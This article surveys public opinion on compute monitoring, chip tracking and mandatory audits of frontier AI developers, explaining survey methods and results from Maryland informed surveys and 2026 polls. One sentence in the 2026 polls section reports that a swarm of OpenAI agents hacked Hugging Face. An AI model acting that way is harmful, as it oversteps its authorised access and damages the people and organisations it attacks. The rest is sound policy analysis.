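# Public preferences on monitoring the compute of AI developers and auditing their work

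## What would be monitored, and how informed opinion is measured

Public preferences on AI oversight are citizens' views on rules for companies that develop artificial intelligence (AI). Some rules let an outside body track the computing power used for large AI models. Others require an *audit*, in which someone other than the team that built an AI system examines the system or its developer against stated criteria. The European Union and several US states have adopted oversight rules for large AI models since 2024, and the US Congress is considering more.

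Few citizens have had reason to think about such rules, so an ordinary poll may collect many *non-attitudes*, answers from people with no settled view on the question. Researchers have therefore also tried to measure *considered opinion*, the view a person holds after receiving balanced information and weighing opposing arguments. Some who study the results conclude that informed citizens want mandatory oversight. Others think citizens want it only within limits that protect privacy and restrain the state, and sceptics reply that the answers depend too much on wording to guide policy. Judging between these views requires some knowledge of what each survey method can detect. It also requires some knowledge of the proposed measures, because a person who approves of an audit may not approve of location tracking.

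### Why regulators look at compute

*Compute* is the computing power, mainly specialised chips in data centres, that developers use to train and run AI models. Engineers measure the compute used for a model in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single arithmetic steps such as a multiplication. Several US laws and bills set their threshold at 10²⁶ operations. A chip that performs 10¹⁵ operations a second would take about 3,200 years to perform that many. Ten thousand such chips would take 116 days, or longer in practice because chips rarely run at full speed during training. Anyone who trains a model of that size must therefore run a very large number of chips for weeks or months.

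Compute is attractive to regulators for reasons set out in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), which compares it with uranium. According to the paper, AI systems become more capable as developers train them with more compute, and the hardware is a "rivalrous physical good", meaning a chip that one company is using is not available to another. Officials can identify, count and track the hardware, and the few bottlenecks in its supply chain make this easier. They can also quantify it by fairly objective features such as operations per second and memory, whereas they can hardly quantify the skill of a research team.

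The comparison is weaker after training. Widespread use of a model takes a lot of compute in total, but no single owner has to hold it. If a developer publishes the model's weights, the numerical parameters set during training, many people can download the model and run it independently. *Compute monitoring* is therefore better suited to the training of large models than to their later use. The term means any rule that lets an outside body learn who is using large amounts of compute, where, and for what.

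### What each measure lets an inspector see

The law may require developers to report any training run above a *compute threshold*, a set amount of training computation. The authority then learns that a large model exists, who trained it and roughly how much computation it took, but nothing about the code or the users unless the law requires more. For example, the EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, and requires the provider to notify the European Commission. Under the Act's timetable, the Commission gained enforcement powers on 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself or through independent experts, and fine the provider.

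AI developers in the United States had a federal reporting duty for a little over a year. President Biden imposed it through *Executive Order 14110* (2023), which set the general reporting threshold at 10²⁶ operations. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, and the policy database AGORA lists it as defunct in its entry *Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use*.

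A law with a compute threshold does not always require compute monitoring. The Illinois Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act of July 2026, or SB 315, also starts at 10²⁶ operations, and the law firm Morrison Foerster notes in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* that the count includes later modifications to an existing model. Its thresholds closely follow those of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, according to another firm's summary, Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). In all three states, developers above the threshold have transparency and safety planning duties. The Illinois General Assembly published the engrossed bill, the text as a chamber passed it, as the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. It lists seven basic items for a developer's public transparency report, including the release date, supported languages and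 intended uses, but not the amount of compute. Developers also do their own counting, so an official who wanted to check the figure would need an independent source of information about chips.

Cloud providers, which rent out computing power over the internet, are one such source. A *know-your-customer rule* requires them to verify the identity of customers who rent large amounts of compute, much as banks must identify account holders. From these records and the billing, an inspector can learn a customer's name, how much compute they rented and for how long. The inspector can't learn what the customer computed unless the rule also requires a declared purpose, and a customer who splits an order among several providers may look small to each of them. The 2023 order told the US Commerce Department to propose identity checks for foreign customers. Current American efforts focus on Chinese developers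 who rent restricted chips in overseas data centres. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) records an interim Commerce rule of 16 November against that practice. A bill called the Remote Access Security Act would give the department authority to regulate such rentals, as The Standard reported in *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips*.

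Chip location checks track where the hardware is. The Chip Security Act, another bill before Congress, would require chipmakers to track advanced AI processors and to notify the government if they suspect that chips have reached prohibited users. It allows for facility inspections, company attestations or "ping-based" signals, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). In a typical ping-based design, a server at a known place sends the chip a message and times the reply. Because no signal travels faster than light, a reply within 10 milliseconds puts the chip at most 1,500 kilometres away, but the timing doesn't show what work the chip is doing.

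People disagree about whether this works at scale. The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which the chipmaker Nvidia belongs, called the mandates "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor of the bill, says Nvidia staff told him privately that the company could do it. They put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment, so Newsroom America's account rests only on what Foster said in an interview in *MIT Technology Review*. Stronger evidence came later, at the end of November, when Nvidia said it would require certain cloud providers outside the United States to use its own location technology, as The Standard reported. In early December congressional leaders agreed to attach the bill to the annual defence package, which had not yet passed when Eastland wrote *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs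 on Nvidia*.

The bill covers chips that leave the United States or move within a foreign country, and is meant to stop smuggling to China. A respondent who favours "tracking AI chips" in a poll about the bill may be expressing a view about China and have no opinion on whether the government should watch an American developer's data centre.

Inspectors who visit a data centre can count chips and compare serial numbers with sales records, but to find out what the chips are computing they also need usage logs, or staff willing to explain them. This makes inspection potentially the most revealing form of compute monitoring and also the most intrusive. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, quotes a committee text of the Act from March that allows "periodic on-site audits or inventories" at the place the exporter declared, as one of about four options from which the Commerce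 Department would choose. Rehman, who disclaims any legal expertise, objects that an owner who knows the date can move incriminating hardware before the auditors arrive, and points out that nuclear inspectors rely on random or short-notice visits. The objection seems right, but surprise visits would be worse for privacy because they give the state more power than announced ones.

Audits examine a developer's conduct or its model, and may not involve its computing hardware. Illinois became the first US state to require annual independent audits of large AI developers when Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026 (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). Earlier frameworks in California, New York and parts of the EU's AI Act generally rely on developers to assess and disclose their own risks. The law firm Cooley, in *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of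 AI regulation* (2026), treats the new requirement as part of a wider shift towards outside verification.

The Illinois bill shows how much an audit can involve. Its engrossed text requires audits of developers that have a model above the threshold and more than $500 million in annual revenue, starting on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after a developer first qualifies, whichever is later. The developer picks and pays the auditor, but neither may have a financial interest in the other, and payment may not depend on the result. The auditor receives all materials "reasonably necessary" for the work, including unredacted documents, although the developer may require review at its own premises and forbid note-taking or copying. The auditor reports whether the developer has substantially complied with the law, describes any material deviations, and assesses its internal controls. Within 30 days, the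 developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report and send the redacted copy to the state's emergency management agency and the attorney general.

The auditor checks whether the company wrote a plan against catastrophic risks, followed it and published what it had to. The text does not require the auditor to run independent tests on the model. Before officials receive the report, the company can make any cuts it considers necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but it must describe and justify them.

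In September 2026 California Governor Gavin Newsom signed two bills regulating AI auditing, AB 1405 and SB 813. According to CIO Dive, AB 1405 creates a state registry for AI auditors with standards of independence, transparency and integrity, and SB 813 sets out how third-party organisations can assess AI systems for compliance with state law. *AB 1405 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2025), a California Senate Judiciary Committee analysis, covers the April 2025 version of the bill, under which auditors enrol through the state's Government Operations Agency and must meet minimum standards when they carry out audits under any state statute. Those other statutes determine which companies need an audit.

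The main federal instrument is the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed on 29 September 2026. The companies agreed to have internal controls, a team that checks them, an independent external auditor or evaluator, and a board committee that receives the reports. As Infosecurity Magazine noted in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, the accord creates no new regulatory requirements. It also does not establish a common government-appointed auditor or specify a testing method, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*.

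Congress had passed no comprehensive AI law when Keith (2026) wrote *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* in early December. The most relevant House bill, the FRONTIER Act, covers developers who train models above 10²⁶ operations. The version introduced in July would have barred states from, among other things, imposing new obligations on third-party audits. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) describes a rewrite by Representative Lori Trahan, one of the sponsors, that would preserve stricter state laws.

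### How researchers measure opinion on these measures

In an ordinary poll, researchers ask a sample of people the same question, weight the answers so that the sample resembles the population, and publish percentages. If the sample is random, they can calculate how far chance alone may have moved the result. The 95 per cent margin of error is at most about 0.98/√n, where n is the number of respondents, or about 3 percentage points for 1,000 people. Such a poll can show what people say without help, how groups differ and, if researchers repeat the identical question, how answers change over the years.

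A poll's margin of error covers only chance in sampling. *What Does the Public Think About AI?* (Dreksler, Law and colleagues, 2025) warns that survey results on AI also depend heavily on question framing, sampling methods and timing, and reports a lack of high-quality studies that track opinion over time. A single poll cannot distinguish a firm opinion on compute thresholds from a guess. Researchers can partly address this by giving random halves of the sample different wordings. If the answers diverge sharply, at least some respondents were reacting to the phrasing. This still does not show what those respondents would think if they knew more.

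An *informed survey* addresses respondents' lack of knowledge by giving them a briefing and arguments for and against a proposal before asking for their verdict. The Program for Public Consultation, a US research group, ran one with 3,610 registered voters in February 2024 (Kull, Fehsenfeld and Lewitus, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2024). Respondents first read an overview of AI, its benefits and the concerns about it, including a note that some experts consider those concerns exaggerated. They then went through the policy options and rated strongly stated arguments on both sides before making a final recommendation. They also scored each proposal from 0 to 10, with 5 as "just tolerable". Before the survey, experts on each side of the debate reviewed the whole text, and the researchers checked that a person with a high-school education could follow it.

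This design shows how people judge a proposal after reading the main considerations. It cannot show that anyone changed their mind, because respondents did not give an opinion before the briefing. To detect a change, researchers would have to ask the question twice or use a *control group*, people who answer the same questions without the briefing. The results also depend heavily on the choice of arguments, which expert review makes fairer but not neutral. Kull and colleagues report reactions to specific arguments about pre-testing AI programs and disclosing training data, but none about audits, so respondents judging audits drew on what they had already read about prevention in general.

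Another weakness is that the sample came from online panels that people join by choice. The researchers balanced and weighted it by age, education, party and other traits, and they report a margin of error of 1.3 to 1.8 percentage points. That is about the margin for a random sample of this size, and it does not account for differences between people who join survey panels and people who do not.

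The audits proposed in this survey would cover programs that make decisions with significant effects on people's lives, such as decisions about loans or hiring. The government or a contractor would look for breaches of regulations, bias and weak security, and the company would have to fix any problems they found. An Illinois auditor instead checks a developer's plan for guarding against catastrophe, so support for one kind of audit is only indirect evidence of support for the other.

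In a *conjoint experiment*, respondents see two versions of a policy side by side and choose one. The researchers vary the policy's features at random. The inspector might be a government agency or a private auditor, the trigger 10²⁵ or 10²⁶ operations, and the records open to inspection chip locations only or usage logs as well. After thousands of choices, the researchers compare how often people picked versions with each feature. Suppose, for illustration, that respondents chose 56 per cent of the versions with a private auditor and 44 per cent of those with a government agency. Having a private auditor instead of a government agency would then raise a version's chance of being chosen by 12 percentage points on average. Random variation lets researchers estimate each feature's effect separately, so the method is well suited to studying how citizens trade oversight against privacy.

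Asking respondents to choose between two versions of a policy is a poor way to measure overall support, because half of the versions shown are always chosen, even if everybody dislikes all of them. Averaging the choices can also hide how strongly people feel, since a minority that cares a great deal about usage logs may outweigh a majority that mildly prefers the opposite. Respondents who have not been briefed may not understand the terms they are choosing between.

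A *Deliberative Poll* measures how opinions in a random sample change after participants learn about and discuss an issue. Participants answer a questionnaire at home, receive balanced briefing materials, discuss them in small groups with a moderator, and agree on questions for a panel of experts with opposing views. They then answer the same questionnaire again, as does a control group that took no part. If, for example, support for inspections rises from 60 to 70 per cent among participants and from 60 to 64 per cent in the control group, the estimated effect of deliberation is the difference between the two changes, 6 percentage points. The other 4 points probably reflect the news or some other outside influence.

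The method can therefore show change, which a survey that asks for an informed opinion only once cannot, but it does not show whether the reading, the experts or the other participants caused the change. People who accept an invitation to hours of discussion may differ from those who decline, and the samples are usually small. *A National Deliberation on AI Policies*, from the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab, reports that a national Deliberative Poll on AI in October 2025 had 202 participants from across the United States and 52 from Colorado, with control groups of 273 and 67. The margin of error for a random sample of 202 is about 7 points, so a shift of 3 or 4 points might be noise. The poll was about Colorado's law on predictive algorithms that make decisions about people, and it did not cover generative AI.

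The organisers of a *citizens' panel*, or citizens' jury, choose a small group to reflect the population in age, sex, education and similar traits, often by lottery among people who have answered an invitation. Over several days the members hear and question witnesses, then draft joint recommendations with reasons and conditions. For example, a panel might accept data-centre inspections provided that a judge approves them and the inspectors may not read customer data. A questionnaire would capture that condition only if its author had thought of it first.

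A panel of a dozen people cannot provide an estimate of a national percentage. Even if the members were a purely random sample and 9 of 12 backed inspections, national support could lie anywhere between about 43 and 95 per cent. The members have also spent days persuading one another, so their votes are not independent. Different witnesses or a more forceful chair might have led them to a different conclusion. Without a second panel on the same question, nobody can tell how much the outcome depended on the particular members, witnesses and chair.

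In online statement voting, participants submit short statements and vote to agree, disagree or pass on those written by others. Software such as Polis, an open-source tool, then groups voters with similar voting patterns and looks for statements that have support in every group. One scoring method multiplies the groups' rates of agreement. A statement with 90 per cent agreement in one group and 20 per cent in another scores 0.18, so it ranks below a statement with 60 per cent in both, which scores 0.36. The method can reveal concerns that researchers had not anticipated. It gives no reliable national figure unless the organisers recruit a representative sample, because participants otherwise come because the topic or a campaign attracted them. Most voters see only some of the statements, and late statements may receive few votes. Voters often receive no briefing, so broad agreement that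 "someone should audit the AI companies" may be no better informed than answers to an ordinary poll.

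## The view that informed citizens want mandatory audits and inspections

Large majorities of citizens still want the government to test and audit AI programs after researchers brief them and show them the main objections. People who favour compulsory oversight can cite this when critics say the public knows too little about AI for its approval to count. Most of the evidence comes from two surveys of this kind by the University of Maryland's Program for Public Consultation. The news release for the second, *Majorities of Republicans and Democrats Overwhelmingly Favor the Government Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2025), quotes the program's director, Steven Kull, who accepts that the public is wary of regulation but thinks it is "clearly more wary of the unconstrained development and use of AI".

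The claim that informed citizens want mandatory audits and inspections is stronger than the claim that regulation is popular. It implies that citizens would accept slower innovation and more powerful officials after thinking about both, and that they want the law to compel companies instead of relying on their promises. The AI Policy Institute, an advocacy group, draws a similar conclusion from a poll of 1,007 likely voters in *The AI Safety Majority* (2026).

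Supporters mostly argue that audits and inspections can prevent harm. Governments require companies to test new drugs before selling them, and supporters think an AI program that decides who gets a loan or a welfare payment can also do harm on a large scale. They add that companies racing to market have a motive to neglect safety, so voluntary promises to test become less reliable as competition increases.

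### The two Maryland surveys

Kull and colleagues call the format of their 2024 survey of 3,610 registered voters a "policymaking simulation" because it is meant to put respondents in a legislator's position. The researchers repeated much of the survey with 1,202 adults between 30 July and 7 August 2025. Experts from each side again reviewed the content beforehand. The full wording of both surveys is public in the Program for Public Consultation's *Survey on Artificial Intelligence* (2024) and *Americans on Artificial Intelligence* (2025). The questions on testing and auditing are almost identical, so the answers can be compared over time.

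Respondents first read that a government can act after a product has harmed someone or intervene beforehand, as it does with medicines. They then considered a proposal to require pre-tests for any new AI program that would make decisions that significantly affect people in areas such as health care, banking, housing and employment. The government, or a third party it had verified, would check whether the program followed regulations and best practices, protected data and avoided unintended bias. A program that failed could not go into general use.

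The audit proposal would apply similar tests to programs already in use. The table shows the percentage in favour of each proposal.

| | Pre-tests, 2024 | Pre-tests, 2025 | Audits, 2024 | Audits, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All respondents | 81 | 79 | 77 | 78 |
| Republicans | 76 | 84 | 74 | 82 |
| Democrats | 88 | 81 | 82 | 78 |
| Independents | 71 | 63 | 73 | 65 |

The national figures moved by no more than two points, within the margin of error, but Republicans replaced Democrats as the more supportive party. Republicans may have become more willing to give the government these powers once their own party ran it, and Democrats less willing, although neither survey measured motives. For supporters of mandatory oversight, the important point is that at least 74 per cent of each party backed each measure under both presidents.

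Support among independents fell eight points on both measures. The fall may reflect a change in the sample rather than a change of mind. The 2025 sample included adults who were not registered to vote, and 21 per cent of its independents had heard nothing at all about recent developments in AI, compared with 8 per cent in 2024.

Acceptability scores also showed support for audits. In 2025, 70 per cent of respondents gave audits more than 5 out of 10, 15 per cent gave exactly 5 ("just tolerable") and 15 per cent gave less. Since 78 per cent favoured audits, at least 8 per cent of the sample favoured them while finding them no better than tolerable, but most supporters scored them above 5.

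In 2025, support for audits rose with education, from 74 per cent among people with a high-school education or less to 92 per cent among those with postgraduate degrees. This is weak evidence that knowledge leads to support, because support also rose with income and the researchers did not test what anybody knew.

The samples are a more serious concern. The 2025 survey again relied on opt-in online panels, and its response rate was 7.9 per cent. The researchers removed people who failed an attention check, read the text too quickly or claimed to have won an Olympic gold medal in the past week. These checks catch careless and dishonest respondents, but they can't make the panels representative.

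### How the objections fared

Respondents rated five arguments for pre-tests and five against, alternating between the two and ending with one against. The next table gives the percentage who found each objection "very" or "somewhat" convincing.

| Argument against government pre-tests | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Officials would gain too much power and build their own bias into the tests | 66 | 69 |
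| Industry can move faster and has already promised to test its products | 59 | 64 |
| Existing law already makes companies liable for harm | 56 | 62 |
| Acting before there is evidence of a problem would hurt innovation and raise prices | 51 | 60 |
| Companies lose customers if they harm them, so the market will solve the problem | 49 | 59 |

The warning about biased officials did best in both years. In 2025, 69 per cent of respondents found it convincing, yet 79 per cent went on to favour testing. Only 21 per cent did not favour testing, so at least 48 per cent must have found the warning convincing and supported testing anyway (69 − 21 = 48, give or take a point for rounding). That is about seven in ten of the people whom the warning convinced. Among Republicans, the same calculation gives at least 57 per cent.

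Supporters of oversight can reasonably cite this as their best evidence. At least 48 per cent of the sample had read the drawback, accepted that it had some force and still wanted the tests. The result is therefore less open to the common criticism that people approve of regulation in polls because nobody has mentioned the drawbacks.

Respondents tended to find arguments of all kinds convincing, which may also help explain the result. Although 69 per cent found the warning convincing, that figure includes 44 points from people who called it only "somewhat" convincing. On average, 63 per cent found an objection convincing in 2025 and 82 per cent found an argument in favour convincing, so many people agreed with both sides. For some of them, "somewhat convincing" may have meant only that the argument was reasonable to make.

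Arguments in favour also drew stronger agreement than objections did. One described an AI program that state governments had used to detect fraud in unemployment insurance. It wrongly accused thousands of people, some of whom lost wages and then their homes. In 2025, 47 per cent found this argument very convincing, while no more than 25 per cent said the same of any objection to pre-tests. An actual case of harm is probably more persuasive than a prediction about bureaucrats, even when researchers word both fairly.

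Between the surveys, the average share of respondents who found the objections convincing rose from 56 to 63 per cent, while the average for the arguments in favour fell from 85 to 82. The gap shrank from about 28 points to 19, but the final verdict hardly changed. The figures are consistent with a robust verdict, as a supporter would argue. But the two samples cover different groups of people, so some of the change may come from how respondents were recruited.

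The bias warning also shows that an objection can remain convincing after the politics behind it change. The researchers took it from the American Accountability Foundation, a conservative group that in 2023 accused the Biden administration of plotting to make AI "woke". The share of Democrats who found it convincing rose from 62 per cent in 2024 to 69 per cent in 2025, when Donald Trump's appointees ran the federal agencies.

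### What the audit result leaves open

All of this concerns pre-tests. Respondents saw no arguments about audits, so they had less to weigh in giving audits 78 per cent support than in giving testing 79 per cent. Nobody raised the difficulties specific to audits: customers may already depend on the product, the costs may recur, and the owner may have to change the product at short notice. Many people may simply have repeated the answer they had just given, which would explain the near-identical support for the two measures.

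The question also wasn't about frontier developers, the companies that train the largest general-purpose models. People can picture the harm when a program wrongly refuses a benefit claim, and can see what an auditor would look for. At a frontier developer, the auditor may be checking precautions against a catastrophe that has never happened. Someone could want a bank's loan program audited but have no opinion about auditing frontier developers, or could think auditing the developers is more urgent. The audit figures don't show which view is more common.

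The surveys also give little indication of how far an auditor may go. Slightly fewer people (74 per cent in 2025) supported making companies tell the government how they had trained their programs, a measure that raises questions about privacy and state power.

### Agencies to monitor large AI projects

In 2024 the Maryland researchers also asked about a new federal agency that would closely monitor AI programs, define best practices, advise Congress and the executive branch, and enforce regulations. The proposal was supported by 74 per cent of respondents, including 68 per cent of Republicans and 81 per cent of Democrats. The more persuasive objection, which 61 per cent found convincing, was that companies could more easily lobby a single agency and shape its rules. The researchers did not repeat the question in 2025.

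Another proposal from 2024, for an international agency to inspect "large-scale AI programs", is the closest either survey came to asking about compute monitoring. The researchers put it to two randomly chosen thirds of the sample, or about 2,400 people. A footnote in the questionnaire credits the idea to a 2023 proposal from OpenAI, an article by Gary Marcus and Anka Reuel in *The Economist*, and the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres.

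Respondents read that some experts feared highly autonomous programs might escape human control and cause massive harm, while others thought these fears were unrealistic and lacked evidence. They also read about a survey in which more than half of AI experts saw at least a 5 per cent chance of extremely bad outcomes, possibly including human extinction.

Under the proposed treaty, member nations would agree on rules to ensure that humans could always shut down large-scale programs, that the programs had strong security against hacking and misuse, and that they did not have major unintended consequences. An international agency would monitor and inspect national projects for compliance. Members would have to disclose information about their large-scale programs and accept inspections, and non-members would face pressure to do the same. The briefing compared the proposal with treaties on nuclear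 and biochemical weapons.

The one argument in favour was that a hacked or rogue AI program in one country could threaten all the others, and 85 per cent found it convincing. The one argument against was that a global agency with sweeping authority to enter private businesses would violate national sovereignty and surely abuse its power, and 58 per cent found that convincing. Overall, 77 per cent wanted the United States to work for such a treaty, including 84 per cent of Democrats and 71 per cent of both Republicans and independents. By the same arithmetic as before, using the unrounded figures, at least 34 per cent found the sovereignty objection convincing but still supported the treaty.

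Support from 77 per cent of respondents is striking for a proposal that Kull and colleagues describe as giving an international organisation "intrusive powers". It would be more striking if the summary just before the final question had mentioned the agency, the disclosure duty and the inspections, but it described only an international treaty to regulate large-scale AI programs. Respondents had read about all three a little earlier, but some supporters may not have had the inspections in mind when they answered.

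The briefing also did not explain how an agency would find large projects. Part of the objection was that programs "exist on computers" and can therefore be developed almost anywhere. Advocates of compute monitoring dispute this, since training the largest models takes huge numbers of chips that inspectors could in principle count. Respondents did not hear that reply, so the objection may have been more persuasive than it would have been in a fuller debate. But nobody asked respondents to approve tracking chips or inspecting data centres either.

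The 2025 questionnaire did not repeat this item. It ended with a related proposal, also tested in 2024, for a treaty to ban weapons that choose to fire without a human decision. A UN agency would inspect members' weapons systems. The closing summary mentioned these inspections in 2025 but not in 2024, and support fell from 81 to 74 per cent. The fall is a reason not to assume that the 77 per cent support in 2024 for an agency for large-scale AI still holds, although weapons are a different subject and support for that agency may not have fallen.

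### Polls from 2026

More recent figures come only from ordinary polls, but they help fill the gap left by the Maryland audit question because several cover AI companies or powerful systems in general. They also measure opinion after a year of alarming news. In July 2026 a swarm of OpenAI's agents hacked the AI company Hugging Face, and by September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, was promising to slow the development of the most advanced models.

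In the Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on 30 September, 86 per cent of Americans supported requiring AI developers to meet independent safety standards "even if it slows down AI development", and 9 per cent opposed it. Ninety-one per cent thought it very or somewhat important that the country establish guardrails for AI systems, and 74 per cent had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. Quinnipiac interviewed 1,202 adults from 24 to 27 September, with a margin of error of 3.5 points, according to Claims Journal's *AI Safety Measures Widely Backed by Most Americans, Poll Finds* (2026). The interviews ended two days before President Trump and the AI companies announced their voluntary accord.

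The Quinnipiac question is useful because it includes a drawback, but it is vague in other respects. It does not specify who would set the standards (a government agency, a professional body or a group of scientists, for example), who would check compliance, or what would happen to a company that failed. Someone who opposes government audits could support "independent safety standards" without contradiction.

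Verasight's *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* covers a proposal closer to an audit of frontier developers. The polling firm found that 89 per cent supported independent, third-party review of the most powerful systems before deployment, and 80 per cent supported federal authority to block a risky one. The nine-point gap suggests that some people who want an outside check do not want to give the government a veto. Even so, the 80 per cent figure is as high as support in the Maryland surveys for pre-tests, a proposal that also included a power to refuse approval. Gallup also found majority support for independent expert testing, in research with the Special Competitive Studies Project, a technology policy group.

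In a Reuters/Ipsos poll of 1,277 people that ended on 20 September, 73 per cent said it was more important for the United States to develop AI safely and responsibly than to stay ahead of the rest of the world, and 23 per cent said the opposite. The same share thought AI companies had not gone far enough to prevent serious harm, and most wanted federal officials to play a major role in setting safety standards, according to The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*. Opinion was less settled on a slowdown, which 55 per cent called a good thing and 13 per cent a bad thing. About a third were unsure or did not answer.

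Other pollsters found a similar order of priorities. *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation* (Balara, 2026) reports that nearly eight in ten registered voters told Fox News in May that it was extremely or very urgent for the federal government to address AI regulation. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) describes an October poll by the AP-NORC Center for Public Affairs Research, in which about eight in ten adults called it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. About half said the same of promoting innovation, and slightly fewer of competing with China.

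CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports on a mid-September YouGov survey of 2,051 adults. More respondents wanted the government to restrict AI than to promote it, but they thought companies and the government should manage it together, and very few wanted development to stop altogether. Audits fit these views fairly well, since a company can keep building while someone else checks its work.

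### Who opposes mandatory oversight, and why

The most powerful opponent is the White House. Its 2025 AI Action Plan recommended against government regulation of AI on the grounds that it would hinder American dominance of the technology. Trump still held this position after the incidents of 2026. He wants AI to keep spreading across the country without restrictions and fears for the US lead over China, Claims Journal reports. After a survey of voters in political battlegrounds found strong support for a federal AI agency and a government-designed safety test, some in the industry similarly warned that such rules could slow development and help China, according to the Washington Examiner's *Artificial intelligence agency and safety rules have overwhelming support, poll shows*.

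Free-market and conservative organisations supplied many of the objections in the Maryland surveys. The researchers drew on the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, for the argument that government should step in only when there is clear evidence of a problem, and on publications from the Federalist Society and the Cato Institute for the arguments against a single AI agency. Those arguments were that the agencies that already oversee banks, hospitals and employers can deal with AI in their own fields, and that a new regulator would over-regulate to justify its existence.

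Many of these opponents accept that outsiders should check AI systems, and even the voluntary accord provides for outside assessment, so the dispute is largely about whether those checks should be mandatory. The distrust of company leaders in the Quinnipiac poll strengthens the case for mandates. So does a Verasight result in which 43 per cent thought regulations drafted by the industry were designed mainly to benefit the companies and 9 per cent thought they were mainly to protect the public.

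The argument about China is harder for supporters to dismiss. Napolitan News Service (2026) asked 1,000 registered voters in March whether the bigger risk was letting companies develop AI with limited regulation or imposing strict regulations that might allow a country like China to take the lead. Forty-three per cent chose limited regulation, 33 per cent chose strict regulation and 23 per cent were not sure. Limited regulation was the more common answer in both parties, but less than half of all voters chose it.

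The poll does not contradict the Maryland results, because "strict government regulations" could mean far more than an annual audit and these voters received no briefing. But it suggests that rivalry with China may be a more damaging objection than any of the five that the Maryland researchers tested against pre-tests. They never presented it to respondents as an argument against tests or audits, although it is the objection the White House relies on most.

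## The view that privacy and limits on state power should set the terms

Many people who want AI developers audited may also want limits on what the auditors can see. According to this view, informed citizens accept mandatory oversight, but only if the law protects personal data and keeps officials from searching wherever they like. People who hold this view can accept the large majorities in the Maryland surveys and still point out that respondents could only accept or reject each proposal, without attaching conditions.

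People who weigh privacy against the benefits of monitoring will accept an intrusion if the benefit is large enough, while those who treat privacy as a condition will refuse until safeguards are in place, however large the benefit. Both groups may support a mild measure, so a single yes-or-no question can't distinguish them. Deliberative studies are more useful because participants can explain what they would insist on, but the studies that explored this most fully were about security technology and health records, not AI companies.

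### Four interests behind the word "privacy"

In debates about oversight, "privacy" can refer to the interests of different people. The most familiar is AI users' interest in keeping their *personal data* private. A data centre that runs a chatbot processes whatever people type into it, which may include symptoms, debts or family quarrels, and an inspector who opened the usage logs could read some of it.

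Companies and researchers who rent compute have an interest in keeping their identity as customers confidential. A start-up, for example, may not want competitors to learn that it is training a large model. Developers also want to protect trade secrets such as their training methods, their choice of data and the model's weights, which can't be recalled once somebody has copied them.

Finally, both citizens and companies have an interest in *freedom from search without a warrant*. A warrant is an order from a judge who has examined the reasons for the search. This interest concerns how officials get information, regardless of what they find, so someone may object to officials entering a building at will even if it contains only numbered chips.

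The table shows what each form of oversight would expose or allow.

| Measure | Users' personal data | Cloud customers' identity | Trade secrets | Search without a warrant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reports above a compute threshold | None | None | Size and timing of training runs | Forced disclosure, no entry |
| Know-your-customer rule | None, unless a private individual rents the compute | Names, amounts and dates | Scale of a customer's projects | Possible, if officials can read the records without a court order |
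| Chip location checks | None | Little | Whereabouts of hardware | Continuing tracking, no entry |
| Data-centre inspection | Usage logs, if inspectors open them | Customer records, if inspectors read them | Hardware layout and current work | Entry, perhaps unannounced |
| Audit of a developer | Users' conversations, if the auditor reads them | Little | Internal documents and test results | Depends on who audits and what the law compels |

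The same measure can be mild or severe depending on its details. An inspector who only counts chips learns almost nothing about users, but one with access to the logs could learn about users, customers and the developer's research. Audits mostly affect trade secrets, so the Illinois bill lets a developer require the auditor to work on its premises and forbid copying, which protects the company more than its users.

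When people tell pollsters that they worry about AI and privacy, they usually fear surveillance carried out *with* AI. They may have in mind cameras that recognise faces or software that reads employees' messages. With compute monitoring, officials watch the companies that build such systems. A person who fears AI surveillance may therefore want more audits, since an auditor could discover that a company had collected face scans illegally. Counting this fear as an objection to oversight would often mean classifying supporters as opponents.

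### A vote in which privacy came first

*Understanding Americans' Views on AI*, a short set of slides by Kroner Dale, Narayanan and Megill, reports the results of an online exercise that used Polis 2.0, a version of the Polis voting tool. More than 1,000 Americans, recruited to match the population on gender, region, income and other traits, cast 87,317 votes on about 150 prepared statements and about 1,000 that participants wrote. Among the topics that participants identified as most important, privacy and surveillance ranked first, ahead of regulation and accountability, deepfakes and misinformation, job losses, and education.

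The slides give no date or sponsor, so readers can't tell what was in the news when people voted or who wrote the prepared statements. Those statements may have influenced what participants then wrote. The slides also give no explanation of how the topics were ranked, and their figures for race add up to 110 per cent.

The total number of votes is large, but the average participant voted on only 77 statements, about 7 per cent of them, and the average statement received about 76 votes. Even for a random sample, 76 votes would give a margin of error of about 11 percentage points.

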